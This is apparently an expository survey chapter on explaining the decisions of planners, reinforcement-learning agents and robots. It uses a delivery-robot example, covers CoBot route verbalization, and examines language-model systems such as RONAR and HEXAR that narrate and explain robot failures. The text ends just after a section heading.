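# Explaining the decisions of robots, planners and multi-agent systems

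## What there is to explain when a system acts over time

Explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning are related branches of artificial intelligence research concerned with systems that choose sequences of actions. These systems include mobile robots, programs that compute schedules and routes, and software that learns by trial and error to play a game or run a machine. People who use, supervise or repair them often cannot see why a system acted as it did, so researchers look for explanations that those people can understand and use.

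Suppose a delivery robot in an office building takes a parcel from the mail room to Room 12 and arrives three minutes later than the recipient expected. The recipient wants to know what happened, and the record of that trip contains the answer. The building manager must decide whether the robot may run during next week's conference, so she wants to know what it would do in situations that have not come up yet, such as a crowded lobby or two urgent parcels at once. A dispatcher is reviewing tomorrow's route and can approve it or send it back. That trip has not happened yet, and he wants reasons to accept the planned route over the one he would have drawn himself.

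A good answer for one of these people can be useless to the others. A minute-by-minute account of the late trip does not let the manager predict what the robot will do in a crowd. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers on learned agents in a similar way, by whether they explain an agent's general behavior, one sequence of events, or one action in one situation. It has no separate category for the dispatcher's question, probably because learned agents seldom submit a plan for approval before they act.

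### Plans and the tasks they solve

The dispatcher's question is the easiest to state exactly, because a planner (a program that computes plans) works from an explicit description of the task. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write a planning task as five components, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that may or may not hold, such as "corridor open". A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, and I is the starting state. G, the goal, is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and any state that contains them satisfies it. A is the set of actions, and C gives each action a cost. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

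For the parcel, with costs in minutes, the actions might look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up parcel | robot in mail room, parcel in mail room | robot holds parcel | parcel in mail room | 1 |
| Take corridor | robot in mail room, corridor open | robot at Room 12 | robot in mail room | 4 |
| Go to lobby | robot in mail room | robot in lobby | robot in mail room | 3 |
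| Go from lobby to Room 12 | robot in lobby | robot at Room 12 | robot in lobby | 4 |
| Hand over parcel | robot at Room 12, robot holds parcel | parcel at Room 12 | robot holds parcel | 1 |

An action a is available in a state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and taking it leads to the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). The action removes the facts it makes false, then adds the facts it makes true. For instance, picking up the parcel replaces "parcel in mail room" with "robot holds parcel" and changes nothing else.

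A plan is a sequence of actions computed in advance to reach the goals. It is valid if each action is available when its turn comes and the final state contains the goals. With the corridor open, the sequence "pick up, take corridor, hand over" is valid and takes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 minutes. The route through the lobby is also valid and takes 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes. An optimal plan here is a valid plan that takes the least time, which is the six-minute one. When the cleaners shut the corridor before the robot sets out, "corridor open" is no longer part of the starting state, so the corridor action is unavailable and the nine-minute plan becomes optimal. This explains the three extra minutes. The robot followed the best available plan, but the recipient did not know that the cleaners had shut the corridor.

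### Policies, rewards and Q-values

A plan is made for one starting state, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may meet. For example, under one policy, a robot in the mail room with a parcel takes the corridor if it is open and the lobby otherwise, and a robot with a low battery goes to the charger. The manager's question about the conference is about the robot's policy, even if nobody has written it down.

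In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. A designer might give a delivery robot −1 for every minute under way and +20 on delivery. The total of future rewards is the return. Many systems multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, so that distant rewards count for less. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines the Q-value of an action a in a state s as the expected discounted return of taking a in s and following the policy from then on. An agent that has the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

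The robot starts in the mail room with the parcel aboard, and γ is 1 to keep the sums easy. If the corridor is open, driving down it and handing over the parcel takes five minutes, for a return of 20 − 5 = 15. Going through the lobby takes eight minutes, for a return of 12. But the robot cannot see from the mail room whether the corridor is open, and the cleaners shut it on half of all mornings. On those mornings, a robot that tries the corridor drives to the far end, turns back and goes through the lobby, which takes 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 16 minutes, for a return of 4. The Q-value of the corridor is then the average of 15 and 4, or 9.5, which is less than the lobby's 12. So the robot goes through the lobby even on mornings when the corridor is open. Someone who sees the empty corridor will want an explanation, and "12 is more than 9.5" is true but helps very little, because it doesn't mention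 the cleaners, the turning back or the lost minutes.

Nor does anybody give the agent these figures. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for the corridor is 10. One trip brings the robot to Room 12 with a reward of −4 and a best onward value of 19, for a total of 15. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward 15, to 10.5.

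### Why explaining a single prediction is not enough

Much of the work on explaining machine learning has dealt with classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return a label. They learn by supervised learning, from examples labeled with the right answer. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the usual explanation for an image classifier as marking the regions of the picture that most influenced the result. In the terms of *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such a model faces an episode of length one, which ends with its prediction, whereas a policy's action produces the next state, in which the same policy must act again.

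The reason for an action may lie hours in the future. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives the example of an electricity network where a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the evening supply within thermal limits. By the evening peak, demand is so high that the network no longer has the flexibility to make the change. Highlighting the features of the network at the moment of the switch, as one would highlight pixels in an image, would miss this reason.

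The agent is also never told the correct action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it receives only a reward, which may be delayed, infrequent or noisy. If the robot turns left at minute four, no label marks the turn as right or wrong, and a turn that looks like a mistake may be part of the best trip available. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that this also makes explanations hard to test (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning). It points out that agents are trained to maximise their total reward over a whole episode, so a person who understands an agent's next move may still not know its goal.

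The person asking may also have a different picture of the task from the planner's, as the recipient did of the corridor. Even a user with all the facts right may be unable to work out that a plan is the best one, because a planner can compare far more alternatives than a person can. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) traces the end user's need for explanation to these two sources. On its account, a user with the same facts and powers of inference as the planner needs no explanation.

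### Foils, and how people explain things to each other

The right answer to a user's question about a plan depends a good deal on what the user expected instead. Fox and colleagues observe that when someone asks "why did you do that?" about a long plan, they may not see which later action the puzzling step makes possible. About a short plan, the same question more likely means "I would have done something else". The alternative the user has in mind is called the foil, and a contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by comparing the system's choice with the foil. Such questions come up just where a planner could be most useful. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that automated advice matters more when it departs from what the user would have done, and that the user then needs an explanation before approving the plan.

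For planning, Chakraborti and colleagues state that a contrastive answer must let the user check that the foil does not solve the task, or solves it no better than the proposed plan. The foil can be a set of plans. In the question "Why does the route avoid the corridor?", it is every plan that uses the corridor. The comparison must also use the same measure for the proposed plan and the foil, since one plan can take longer than another and still cost less money.

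Fox and colleagues single out "Because it got me closer to the goal" as an empty answer. It would fit nearly every step of any sensible plan, so it doesn't explain why the system chose one step rather than another. They are no keener on retelling the algorithm's steps in plain English. The first expert systems did something close to this when they displayed the inference rules behind a conclusion, as *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes.

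The case for contrastive explanation comes largely from outside computing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social-science publications on how people explain things and identified three properties of explanations that planning researchers have since taken up.

Human explanations are contrastive, in the sense just given. Miller uses the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Human explanations are also selective. People rarely want every cause and settle for one or two. A foil helps to pick them because only the differences between the two cases need mentioning. The robot's task description may contain hundreds of facts about doors, batteries and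 lifts, but the recipient who expected the corridor route needs only the one about the cleaners. Explanations are also social, in that the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe already. A doctor explains a diagnosis to a colleague in terms she would not use with the patient.

Miller adds that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. For the robot with the figures 9.5 and 12, the explanation "The cleaners often shut the corridor, and then I have to turn back" will probably satisfy people more than a bare percentage.

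Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil, stated or not. Many hold that it does, but Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of events in reply. Miller also leaves accounts of "what happened" outside the scope of his review. His three properties therefore fit the dispatcher's question very well, but they fit the recipient's less well if she only wants the story of the trip. In practice, users often leave the foil unstated, so the system has to ask for it or guess.

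### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Suppose the robot says it avoided the empty corridor that morning because the corridor was crowded. This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, who avoid crowds themselves. But the robot never looked into the corridor, and it chose its route because of the value it had learned for the lobby. The explanation is therefore not faithful, meaning that it does not report what in fact determined the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, describes how a system can give plausible explanations that are not faithful. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing sentences, but there is no guarantee that they match the process behind the decision.

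Sreedharan and colleagues offer something close to a test. If an explanation is sound, the decision should change once the stated condition no longer holds. An applicant who is told she was refused a loan for lack of collateral can fairly expect the loan once she provides some. The robot would still head for the lobby if the supposed crowd were cleared, so its explanation fails the test.

Anyone with a planner's task description can check that a plan is valid or optimal without knowing how the planner found it. An explanation based on such a check shows that the plan is good. Miller calls this a justification and distinguishes it from an account of the actual decision process. The two coincide if the planner searched for the cheapest plan. If it stopped at the first valid plan it found, and that plan happened to be the cheapest, "I chose it because it is the cheapest" would be a correct justification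 but an unfaithful explanation.

Views differ on whether unfaithfulness matters if the user ends up doing the right thing. Miller allows that a less likely but convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get a person to act in some positive way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by contrast, treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation persuades whether or not the system was right. The second view seems stronger for someone in the dispatcher's position. He is there to catch bad plans, and he can't do that if the explanation makes every plan look sensible.

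### Ways to measure whether an explanation helps

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares the tests that researchers can give to users of an explanation. In the simplest, researchers show people a state and an explanation and ask them to predict the agent's next action. This works in almost any setting, but people can often guess the answer, and predicting one step correctly is weak evidence that they understand an agent that takes thousands. The test also excludes explanations that mention the next action, even useful ones.

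Identifying an agent's goal involves its behavior over a longer time scale. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, then ask users which goal a given agent is pursuing. The researchers know the correct answer because they chose the reward. This method requires extra training, and the explanation cannot simply state the goal.

When people and agents work together, researchers can measure how well they do the task. This measure comes closest to what most users care about, but people may do well without the explanation, so the score is of little use without a comparable group that gets no explanation. Time taken is easy to record in any of these tests, but it is very noisy.

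When a planner submits its plans for approval, the natural measure of an explanation is whether users accept good plans and reject bad ones. A study has to measure both, because a user who approves everything will accept every good plan. If all the plans in a study were sound, an explanation that only raised users' confidence would look like a success.

Self-report is a user's own rating of understanding, trust or satisfaction. Gyevnar and Towers consider it useful for learning what people prefer, but warn that the ratings can change with the wording of a question and with who answers it. A recipient who rates the robot's story about the crowded corridor as completely clear has reported her opinion accurately, but would still predict the wrong route tomorrow.

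## How a robot turns its log of a route into a narrative

The robot has already recorded the trip that the recipient of the late parcel is asking about, but she could not read the record. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots are mobile robots that carry things and escort visitors around its office buildings. They log messages from more than 50 internal channels at 60 a second (Perera and Veloso, 2018, *Interpretability of a Service Robot*). Developers search these files for faults. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists questions that other people might ask the robot, including "Why are you late?" and "What happened by the elevator?"

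Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) proposed verbalization, which their paper *Verbalization* defines as "the process by which an autonomous robot converts its own experience into language". They chose the name to parallel visualization. One of their intended users was an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late.

A verbalised route can look a lot like a set of directions. One missing turn can make directions useless to somebody following them, whereas an account of a past trip can leave out nearly every turn but has to match what happened. Rosenthal and colleagues' program does not distinguish between the two. It turns a route into sentences whether or not the robot has driven it yet, and the times in those sentences may be expected or actual.

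Describing a route is also different from justifying it. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) gives the example of a robot that arrives by Fifth Avenue. The robot describes its trip by naming the street and explains its choice by adding that this was the shortest way. The 2016 program only describes routes.

### Three settings for one route

A researcher tracing a fault may want coordinates, while someone walking beside the robot may only want to know how far they have come. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore gave the program three settings and call the set of all their combinations the verbalisation space.

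The level of abstraction determines the words the robot uses to describe its route. Level 1 uses raw coordinates, with a building and a floor. Level 2 uses angles, distances and times. Level 3 replaces the angles with left turns, right turns and straight stretches, and level 4 uses the names of places on the map, such as rooms, corridors and bridges.

Locality sets how much of the route the narrative covers. It can cover the whole route, a region (one building or one floor), or the surroundings of a landmark, such as everything within a fixed distance of the eighth-floor kitchen.

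Specificity sets how much detail the narrative gives. A general picture describes the route as one piece, a summary has one piece for each floor of each building, and a detailed narrative covers every straight stretch between turns.

With four levels of abstraction and three each of locality and specificity, there are 36 combinations. Selvaraj tabulates what the robot mentions when locality is the whole route:

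| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | start and end coordinates | total distance and time | total distance and time | first and last landmark |
| Summary | start and end coordinates on each floor | distance and time on each floor | distance and angles on each floor | first and last landmark on each floor |
| Detailed narrative | start and end coordinates, time for each stretch | angle of each turn, distance and time for each stretch | direction of each turn, distance for each stretch | every landmark on the way |

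The settings are less independent than the paper suggests by calling them orthogonal. Abstraction affects which facts the robot reports as well as how it words them. A user who moves from level 2 to level 4 because she prefers room names to meters also loses every mention of time.

### From Office 3201 to Office 7416

The program, called the Variable Verbalization algorithm, needs a map, a route and a choice of settings. The map consists of points joined by edges, and each edge has a length and a travel time. People have labeled points with room numbers and room types, and listed the points in each corridor or bridge. A route is a start, a finish and a chain of straight edges between them.

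Rosenthal and colleagues work through a route from Office 3201, on the third floor, to Office 7416, on the seventh. A researcher wants to hear about every part of it, by name. A person accompanying the robot only wants to know how far they went on the seventh floor. The algorithm takes the same six steps for both:

| Step | Researcher: level 4, whole route, detailed narrative | Companion: level 2, seventh floor, general picture |
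|---|---|---|
| Choose the vocabulary | names of rooms, corridors and bridges | angles, meters and seconds |
| Annotate the route | attach a name to each point | attach a distance to each edge |
| Cut to the part of interest | keep everything | keep only the seventh floor, with a new start and finish |
| Divide into segments | merge neighboring points that share a name, which leaves seven segments | combine all remaining edges into one segment |
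| Fill in templates | one sentence per segment, such as "I passed the kitchen" | one sentence with gaps for the distance, the time and the floor |
| Join the sentences | link them with "then" | nothing to link |

The researcher hears that the robot started at Office 3201, went along the 3200 corridor, took the lift to the seventh floor, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, and followed the 7400 corridor to Office 7416. The companion hears "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

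The authors wrote the templates by hand. To avoid repetition, the program picks some of the verbs at random, so the robot may say that it "visited" a room or that it "passed" it. The two verbs differ slightly in meaning, and someone trying to find out where the robot spent its time could reasonably take "visited the kitchen" to mean that it stopped there.

Labeling the map by hand takes more work, and Selvaraj considers it impractical for large or changing environments. As a first step toward automating it, he or she trained an image classifier to recognize the floor from the view outside the lift. The classifier labeled every test picture correctly, but the test had only five pictures for each of six floors, and the conditions were much like those in training. It might be less accurate in a busy lift hall, and a wrong label would put a fluent but false sentence into the narrative.

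### What the first experiment measured

To see whether the settings made a difference, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 12 routes within a single floor and 12 across several floors, and ran the algorithm on each route with all 36 combinations, producing 864 narratives. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction. Summaries averaged 14 to 21 words and general pictures 10 to 18. Their lengths are similar because a summary has one sentence per floor, so on a single-floor route it is identical to the general picture.

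The number of numerals also changed, and most level 4 narratives contained none because landmarks have names, although the detailed ones included office numbers. Short narratives were wordier at level 4 than at levels 2 and 3 because naming a landmark takes more words than stating a distance. Narrowing the locality reduced the number of both words and numerals.

The authors conclude that they succeeded in varying the narratives, and the counts support that. But nobody listened to the narratives in this experiment, so it gives no evidence that a 100-word account informs a person better than a 15-word one, or that the researcher and the companion got what they needed. Testing understanding requires asking people questions. For example, in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, a 2025 user study, participants saw a picture of the scene and a gradually lengthening description of the robot's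 plan. At each step they had to say which of three goals the robot was pursuing, or that they did not know.

### Changing the narrative by asking

Few visitors would ask a robot for "level 4, whole route, summary", so Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, set out to infer the settings from ordinary requests. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office. On each of 12 pages, participants wrote a request for one kind of account, saw an example of what the robot could say, and then wrote a request for a different kind. On one page, for example, they wrote how they would get the robot to "thoroughly recount its path" and then how they would ask for something briefer. The survey never mentioned the three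 settings. The researchers used the resulting 2,400 requests to train a classifier that maps a sentence to a point in the verbalisation space.

The classifier's accuracy rose with the number of participants. Perera and colleagues take this as a sign that people's diverse wording shares a manageable set of keywords, and that 100 people are enough to find it.

A user can also adjust an account after hearing it. If she asks the robot to tell her "exactly" what happened on its "whole path", it gives a detailed narrative of the entire route. It uses a high level of abstraction by default because she expressed no preference about abstraction. If she then asks only about what happened near the elevator, the robot narrows the locality to that area and keeps the other two settings the same.

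This makes the settings much easier to use but doesn't add to them. Accuracy in this study means recognizing which setting a request calls for. The researchers wrote the survey questions to cover the settings they already had, so participants had little reason to ask for something the robot could not provide.

### A humanoid robot in a kitchen

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) extended verbalisation to ARMAR-III, a two-armed robot that can open a fridge, pour, and wipe a table. A kitchen task involves hands and objects as well as a route, so the researchers had to decide what the robot should record. Their program monitors the plan and the sensors, and it writes a record when the robot begins a new step of its plan, heads for a new point on the floor, moves a hand, or grasps or releases something. It infers a grasp when the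 finger joints close by more than a set amount. To make the coordinates readable, it looks up the nearest labeled place, such as the sideboard or a corner of the table.

Zhu and colleagues kept abstraction and specificity but replaced locality with what they call the semantic level. Levels 1 and 2 describe the task and the steps of the plan, and level 3 describes the movements themselves. A user narrows the account by giving a time or an object of interest. At semantic level 2, the robot reports that it took four seconds to pick up a green cup at the sink with its right hand. At level 3, it reports that the hand moved 44.345375 millimeters.

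The paper begins by noting that people wonder what happened when a robot is late or makes a mistake. But the test took place in a simulator where the robot's actions did not fail, so there were no mishaps to describe. The researchers found that the text varied with the settings as intended, but they report no test with listeners. The templates were again handmade. Later systems leave the wording to language models, and *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes one with separate modes for alerts, general information and debugging.

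### The robot that waited for the lift

A trip with a delay is harder to verbalise than an uneventful one. CoBots have no hands, so they ask people to press the lift buttons. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-week deployment in which 66 of 140 tasks involved the lift. If nobody helps, the robot can keep waiting, and in one version it emails its developers after a fixed time.

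Suppose that on its way to Office 7416 the robot waits five minutes on the third floor for someone to come. At abstraction level 4, its narrative omits the delay. The robot names the same seven parts of the route as it would after a trip with no wait, and every sentence is true. If the recipient asks what happened near the elevator, she learns only that the robot took it. The companion's setting also omits the delay, because it covers only the seventh floor and still gives 56.18 meters and 75 seconds.

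Five of the 12 combinations in Selvaraj's table include time: the general picture at levels 2 and 3, the summary at level 2, and the detailed narrative at levels 1 and 2. These reveal the delay only if the program uses actual times. If it used the expected times from the route plan, the robot would describe the trip as if it had run on schedule.

With actual times, the general picture gives only a total that is five minutes too long, which the recipient already knew. The level 2 summary shows on which floor the robot lost the time, if the log counts the wait as part of the third floor. The detailed narrative at level 2 comes closest to explaining the delay, because it can report several minutes for a stretch of a few meters, and an engineer would probably guess from this that the robot waited. The robot can't say so directly, because none of the published templates has a verb for waiting.

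The robot does have the information. According to Perera and Veloso, a CoBot logs its current subtask, the number of people it detects and the questions it asks, among other things. Their system searches these logs to answer questions about time and distance. For example, it answers "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" with the average recorded time of escort tasks to that room. They tested it on 133 questions from 20 people. The robot started with no stored meanings for people's expressions and asked about those it did not know. By the end, it could interpret about five questions in seven without asking for help or making a mistake. The recipient could use such a system to compare today's delivery with the usual one and confirm that the robot was late. The system would not explain the delay, because it computes totals, averages and extremes and does not look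 for causes.

A programmer could add a template that lets the robot say "I waited five minutes by the elevator because nobody came to press the button." This would satisfy many recipients because it gives the one difference between this trip and the punctual trip they expected, much as Miller's account of contrastive explanation recommends. The building manager, who wants to prevent the next delay, might also ask why the robot didn't look for help in a nearby office. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues found that a CoBot that looked for help in nearby offices completed its tasks four minutes faster on average than one that only waited at the elevator. To answer her, the robot would have to compare the wait with a trip it never made, which a log of its actions cannot contain.

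## Language models that narrate robot experience and explain failures

The CoBot that waited five minutes for the elevator could not report the wait because no template had a verb for waiting. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write new text on request, needs no template and can describe the wait if given a record of it. But it can also write an equally smooth sentence about something that never happened, and much of the recent research tries to prevent this.

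A robot's cameras, joints and planner produce data at different rates, and even a few minutes of it is more than a language model can use well. Developers therefore use a program to pick out key events and turn the data around each one into a structured summary. A language model then uses the summaries to write a narration or answer a question.

REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song presented in 2023, was an early system of this kind. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. REFLECT builds its summary from the robot's plan, recorded sound and a scene graph, a list of the objects in view and their relative positions. It then checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If one failed, the language model has to explain what went wrong in carrying out the plan. If the robot achieved them all, the model looks for a fault in the plan itself.

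### How RONAR gets from sensor data to sentences

RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, takes a similar approach. The researchers tested it on Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot, while it did four household jobs, including putting a dirty cup in the sink.

RONAR first aligns the data at intervals of 0.2 seconds. At each interval it measures how much the camera image and the joints have moved. It adds up the amounts by which these measures exceed their averages for the task, in standard deviations, and marks a key event when the total since the last event reaches 80. For example, if one measure stays two standard deviations above its average while the rest stay below theirs, RONAR marks an event every 40 intervals, or eight seconds. It also marks an event whenever the planner moves to a new step.

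This rule favors movement. A robot waiting for an elevator moves less than average, so the wait adds nothing to the total. RONAR would mark only the beginning and end of the wait, and only if the planner treats waiting as a separate step.

Keeping only key events makes the record much shorter but loses some failures. In the researchers' recordings, the rule kept about 30 of 1,018 intervals per run, and only 62% of failures had a key event within 1.5 seconds. Most of that coverage came from the planner's changes of step, which alone produced 12 events per run and caught 57% of failures.

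For each key event, RONAR writes three summaries. The first lists nearby objects with their distances and relative positions. The second gives the state of every joint, both as a number and in plain words, so an arm at 19.23% of its full extension is also described as "mostly retracted". The third gives the steps of the plan, the current step and the outcome of each earlier step. Those outcomes help explain a failure caused by a mistake several steps earlier.

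The language model then writes the narration in one of three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention. Info mode takes several sentences to describe what the robot sees, does and plans, without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode gives all the details, including numbers and the names of parts.

To avoid repetition, the model also receives everything it has already told the user. In the paper's notation, the new narration is nₜ = LLM(Nₜ₋₁, sₜ | m), where Nₜ₋₁ is all the earlier narrations, sₜ the latest summary and m the mode. If the robot has already announced that it is driving to the sink, the next narration can move on to looking for it. However, any early mistake also stays in the history, and the model receives it again each time it writes.

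### What the tests of RONAR measured

The researchers recorded 70 runs with more than 70 failures, and experts noted when and why each failure happened and how to recover from it. When other experts judged the systems' answers, RONAR scored about 11% higher than REFLECT at foreseeing and at explaining failures, and about the same at finding when they occurred. REFLECT had to work without sound because the Stretch has no microphone. The full RONAR system was 50% better at finding the moment of failure and 19% better at explaining it than a version that used only camera images.

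Twenty-four people then took part in two studies. In one, they rated narrations of three scenes from 1 to 5 for naturalness, informativeness and coherence. RONAR's narrations averaged 4.50 overall, compared with 4.13 for a language model that received the raw data and 2.81 for REFLECT. The participants were not asked whether the narrations were true.

The other study came closer to measuring performance. Each participant looked at four failures from the cup task, each through a different interface: plain video, video with plots of the sensor readings, selected frames without narration, or the full RONAR display. There were 24 participants, one for each possible pairing of failures with interfaces. They had to say when each failure happened and then, after seeing the correct time, explain the failure in a sentence or two. Three robotics experts graded the explanations.

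People using RONAR were about as accurate as people watching plain video, but significantly faster. Adding sensor plots to the video did not make people more accurate, probably because few knew how to read this robot's plots.

The study does not test the paper's claim that RONAR makes recovery from failures more efficient, because no participant had to get the robot working again. Experts compared RONAR's suggested recoveries with their own, which tests the system's advice but not what people do with it. The study does show that narration can help people diagnose a failure faster, at least for a mostly young and highly educated group looking at four failures of one robot.

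### Two explanations for a missed cup

Suppose a kitchen robot fails to pick up a cup because its detector put the cup eight centimeters to the left of where it really stood. The log might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0:21 | detector locates the cup near the left edge of the tray |
| 0:24 | step "pick up cup" begins |
| 0:29 | gripper reaches the recorded position |
| 0:30 | fingers close completely |
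| 0:31 | step "pick up cup" fails |
| 0:36 | detector locates the cup 8 cm farther right |

From these entries, a language model could write, "I reached for the cup where I had located it, but my fingers closed on nothing. When I looked again, the cup was eight centimeters to the right." If the model has only the camera image from 0:31, which shows a closed gripper beside a wet cup, it might write, "The cup was slippery and slid out of my fingers."

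The second explanation is shorter and perhaps more convincing, since people often drop wet cups. But a user who believes it will dry the cup, and the robot will miss again. A user given the first explanation could move the camera or turn on a light. However, the log entries would be the same if someone had pushed the cup aside between 0:21 and 0:29, so a careful narration would report the two positions without claiming to know why they differ.

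*I Can Tell What I am Doing* describes a real case much like this one. The robot's arm was sticking out and had caught on a chair outside the camera's view. Most participants thought the robot could not find the sink. Because RONAR had the joint readings, its narration was able to mention the extended arm and warn that something might obstruct the robot.

### The trouble with fluent text

The main objection to using language models here is that fluent text hides errors. A template program that lacks a fact omits the sentence or leaves a visible gap, whereas a language model can fill in a guess that reads just like the true sentences around it. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, warn that without suitable logs, a model's answers may be plausible text unconnected to what the robot did.

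The problem remains even when the model has the logs. In one example published with RONAR, the robot was about to open a microwave. A rival system, which gave the camera image and raw data straight to a model, reported that the robot had already opened it. The model cited as proof two completed steps whose names contained the words "open microwave", but in those steps the robot had only driven to the microwave and detected it. RONAR described the scene correctly, but it also reported that the path was clear because it had detected no other objects nearby, which is doubtful because a detector can miss things.

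The usual reply is that developers can tie each statement to the robot's recorded state, which is called grounding, and check the result. Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

### A separate explainer for each component

HEXAR gives each of a robot's components its own explainer. Love and colleagues used a TIAGo home robot with a planner and four skills: driving, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. The driving explainer is a language model that takes the navigation logs as input. The speaking explainer is a simple template, since it covers only one kind of failure. When the robot fails to get help from someone, a causal model works out what change would have led to success. If a skill has failed or the plan is invalid, HEXAR calls the explainer for that component. Otherwise, a language model selects an explainer based on the question.

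The researchers staged 20 situations, varied the robot's instructions in three ways and asked three questions about each combination, for 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the same information, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

| | Gave the root cause | Included a false statement | Fully accurate | Average time |
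|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| One model, all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged version found the cause nearly as often as HEXAR but added far more false statements. In one situation the robot was on its charger, which disables autonomous driving. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged version gave it too, but also claimed that the plan was wrong because it left out a trip to the kitchen for the coffee. The plan had no such fault, but an explainer reported one anyway, and the final text presented both reasons with equal confidence.

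Giving a model more information can therefore make its explanations less accurate. HEXAR's good results depend on choosing the right explainer, which it did in 179 of 180 cases. But the researchers had assigned each situation to one component, and HEXAR consulted only one explainer at a time. If a bad plan and a blocked corridor both contributed to a delay, HEXAR would probably explain only one of them. Three of the paper's authors marked the answers without knowing which system had written each one.

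### Looking up the answer before writing it

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, worked with a robot arm on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. Their system looks for a difference between what the user believes and what the robot has stored, and explains that difference. Say the user asks why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup". A language model matches the phrase to an entry such as "green mug" and then goes through four checks:

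1. If the robot's database has no such kind of object, the robot explains that it does not know it.
2. If the robot can already perform the action, it tells the user so.
3. If the robot has not located the object in the current scene, it explains that.
4. If some condition for the action is missing, it names the condition. If the action is not on its list at all, it explains that it has not learned it.

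The user can then disagree. If she insists that the cup is there, a vision-language model searches the camera image for it and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the robot adds the cup to its records anyway, and the user steers the gripper toward the cup to show the robot where it is. If she objects that the microwave is open, the robot changes its record to "open". The user can therefore correct the robot's mistakes, but she can also introduce errors into records that were right.

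The test used 40 short episodes, each run three times:

| Task | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a failure to locate an object | 39 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet condition, such as a closed door | 33 | 78.79% |
| Suggest how to recover | 48 | 78.12% |

A model that was given the image but none of the robot's records did considerably worse on all three. These scores average the judgments of one author and the language model that wrote the answers. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, but a model may well miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

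Many of the errors in the second row came from names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. When Besch and colleagues supplied a short dictionary of these names, the score rose to 92.42%. In an earlier trial, the model took a green apple as evidence that a greenish mug was present. Grounding therefore depends on how well the model interprets the records.

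The perfect score for locating objects also comes from a narrow test of whether the robot could correctly explain that an object was or wasn't in its records. The cup that stood eight centimeters from its recorded position is in the records, and the system treats it as graspable. The second check would therefore end the search, and the robot would tell the user that it can pick up the cup. The system would examine the camera picture only after the user objected, and a new view might then correct the position.

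### Letting rules supply the facts

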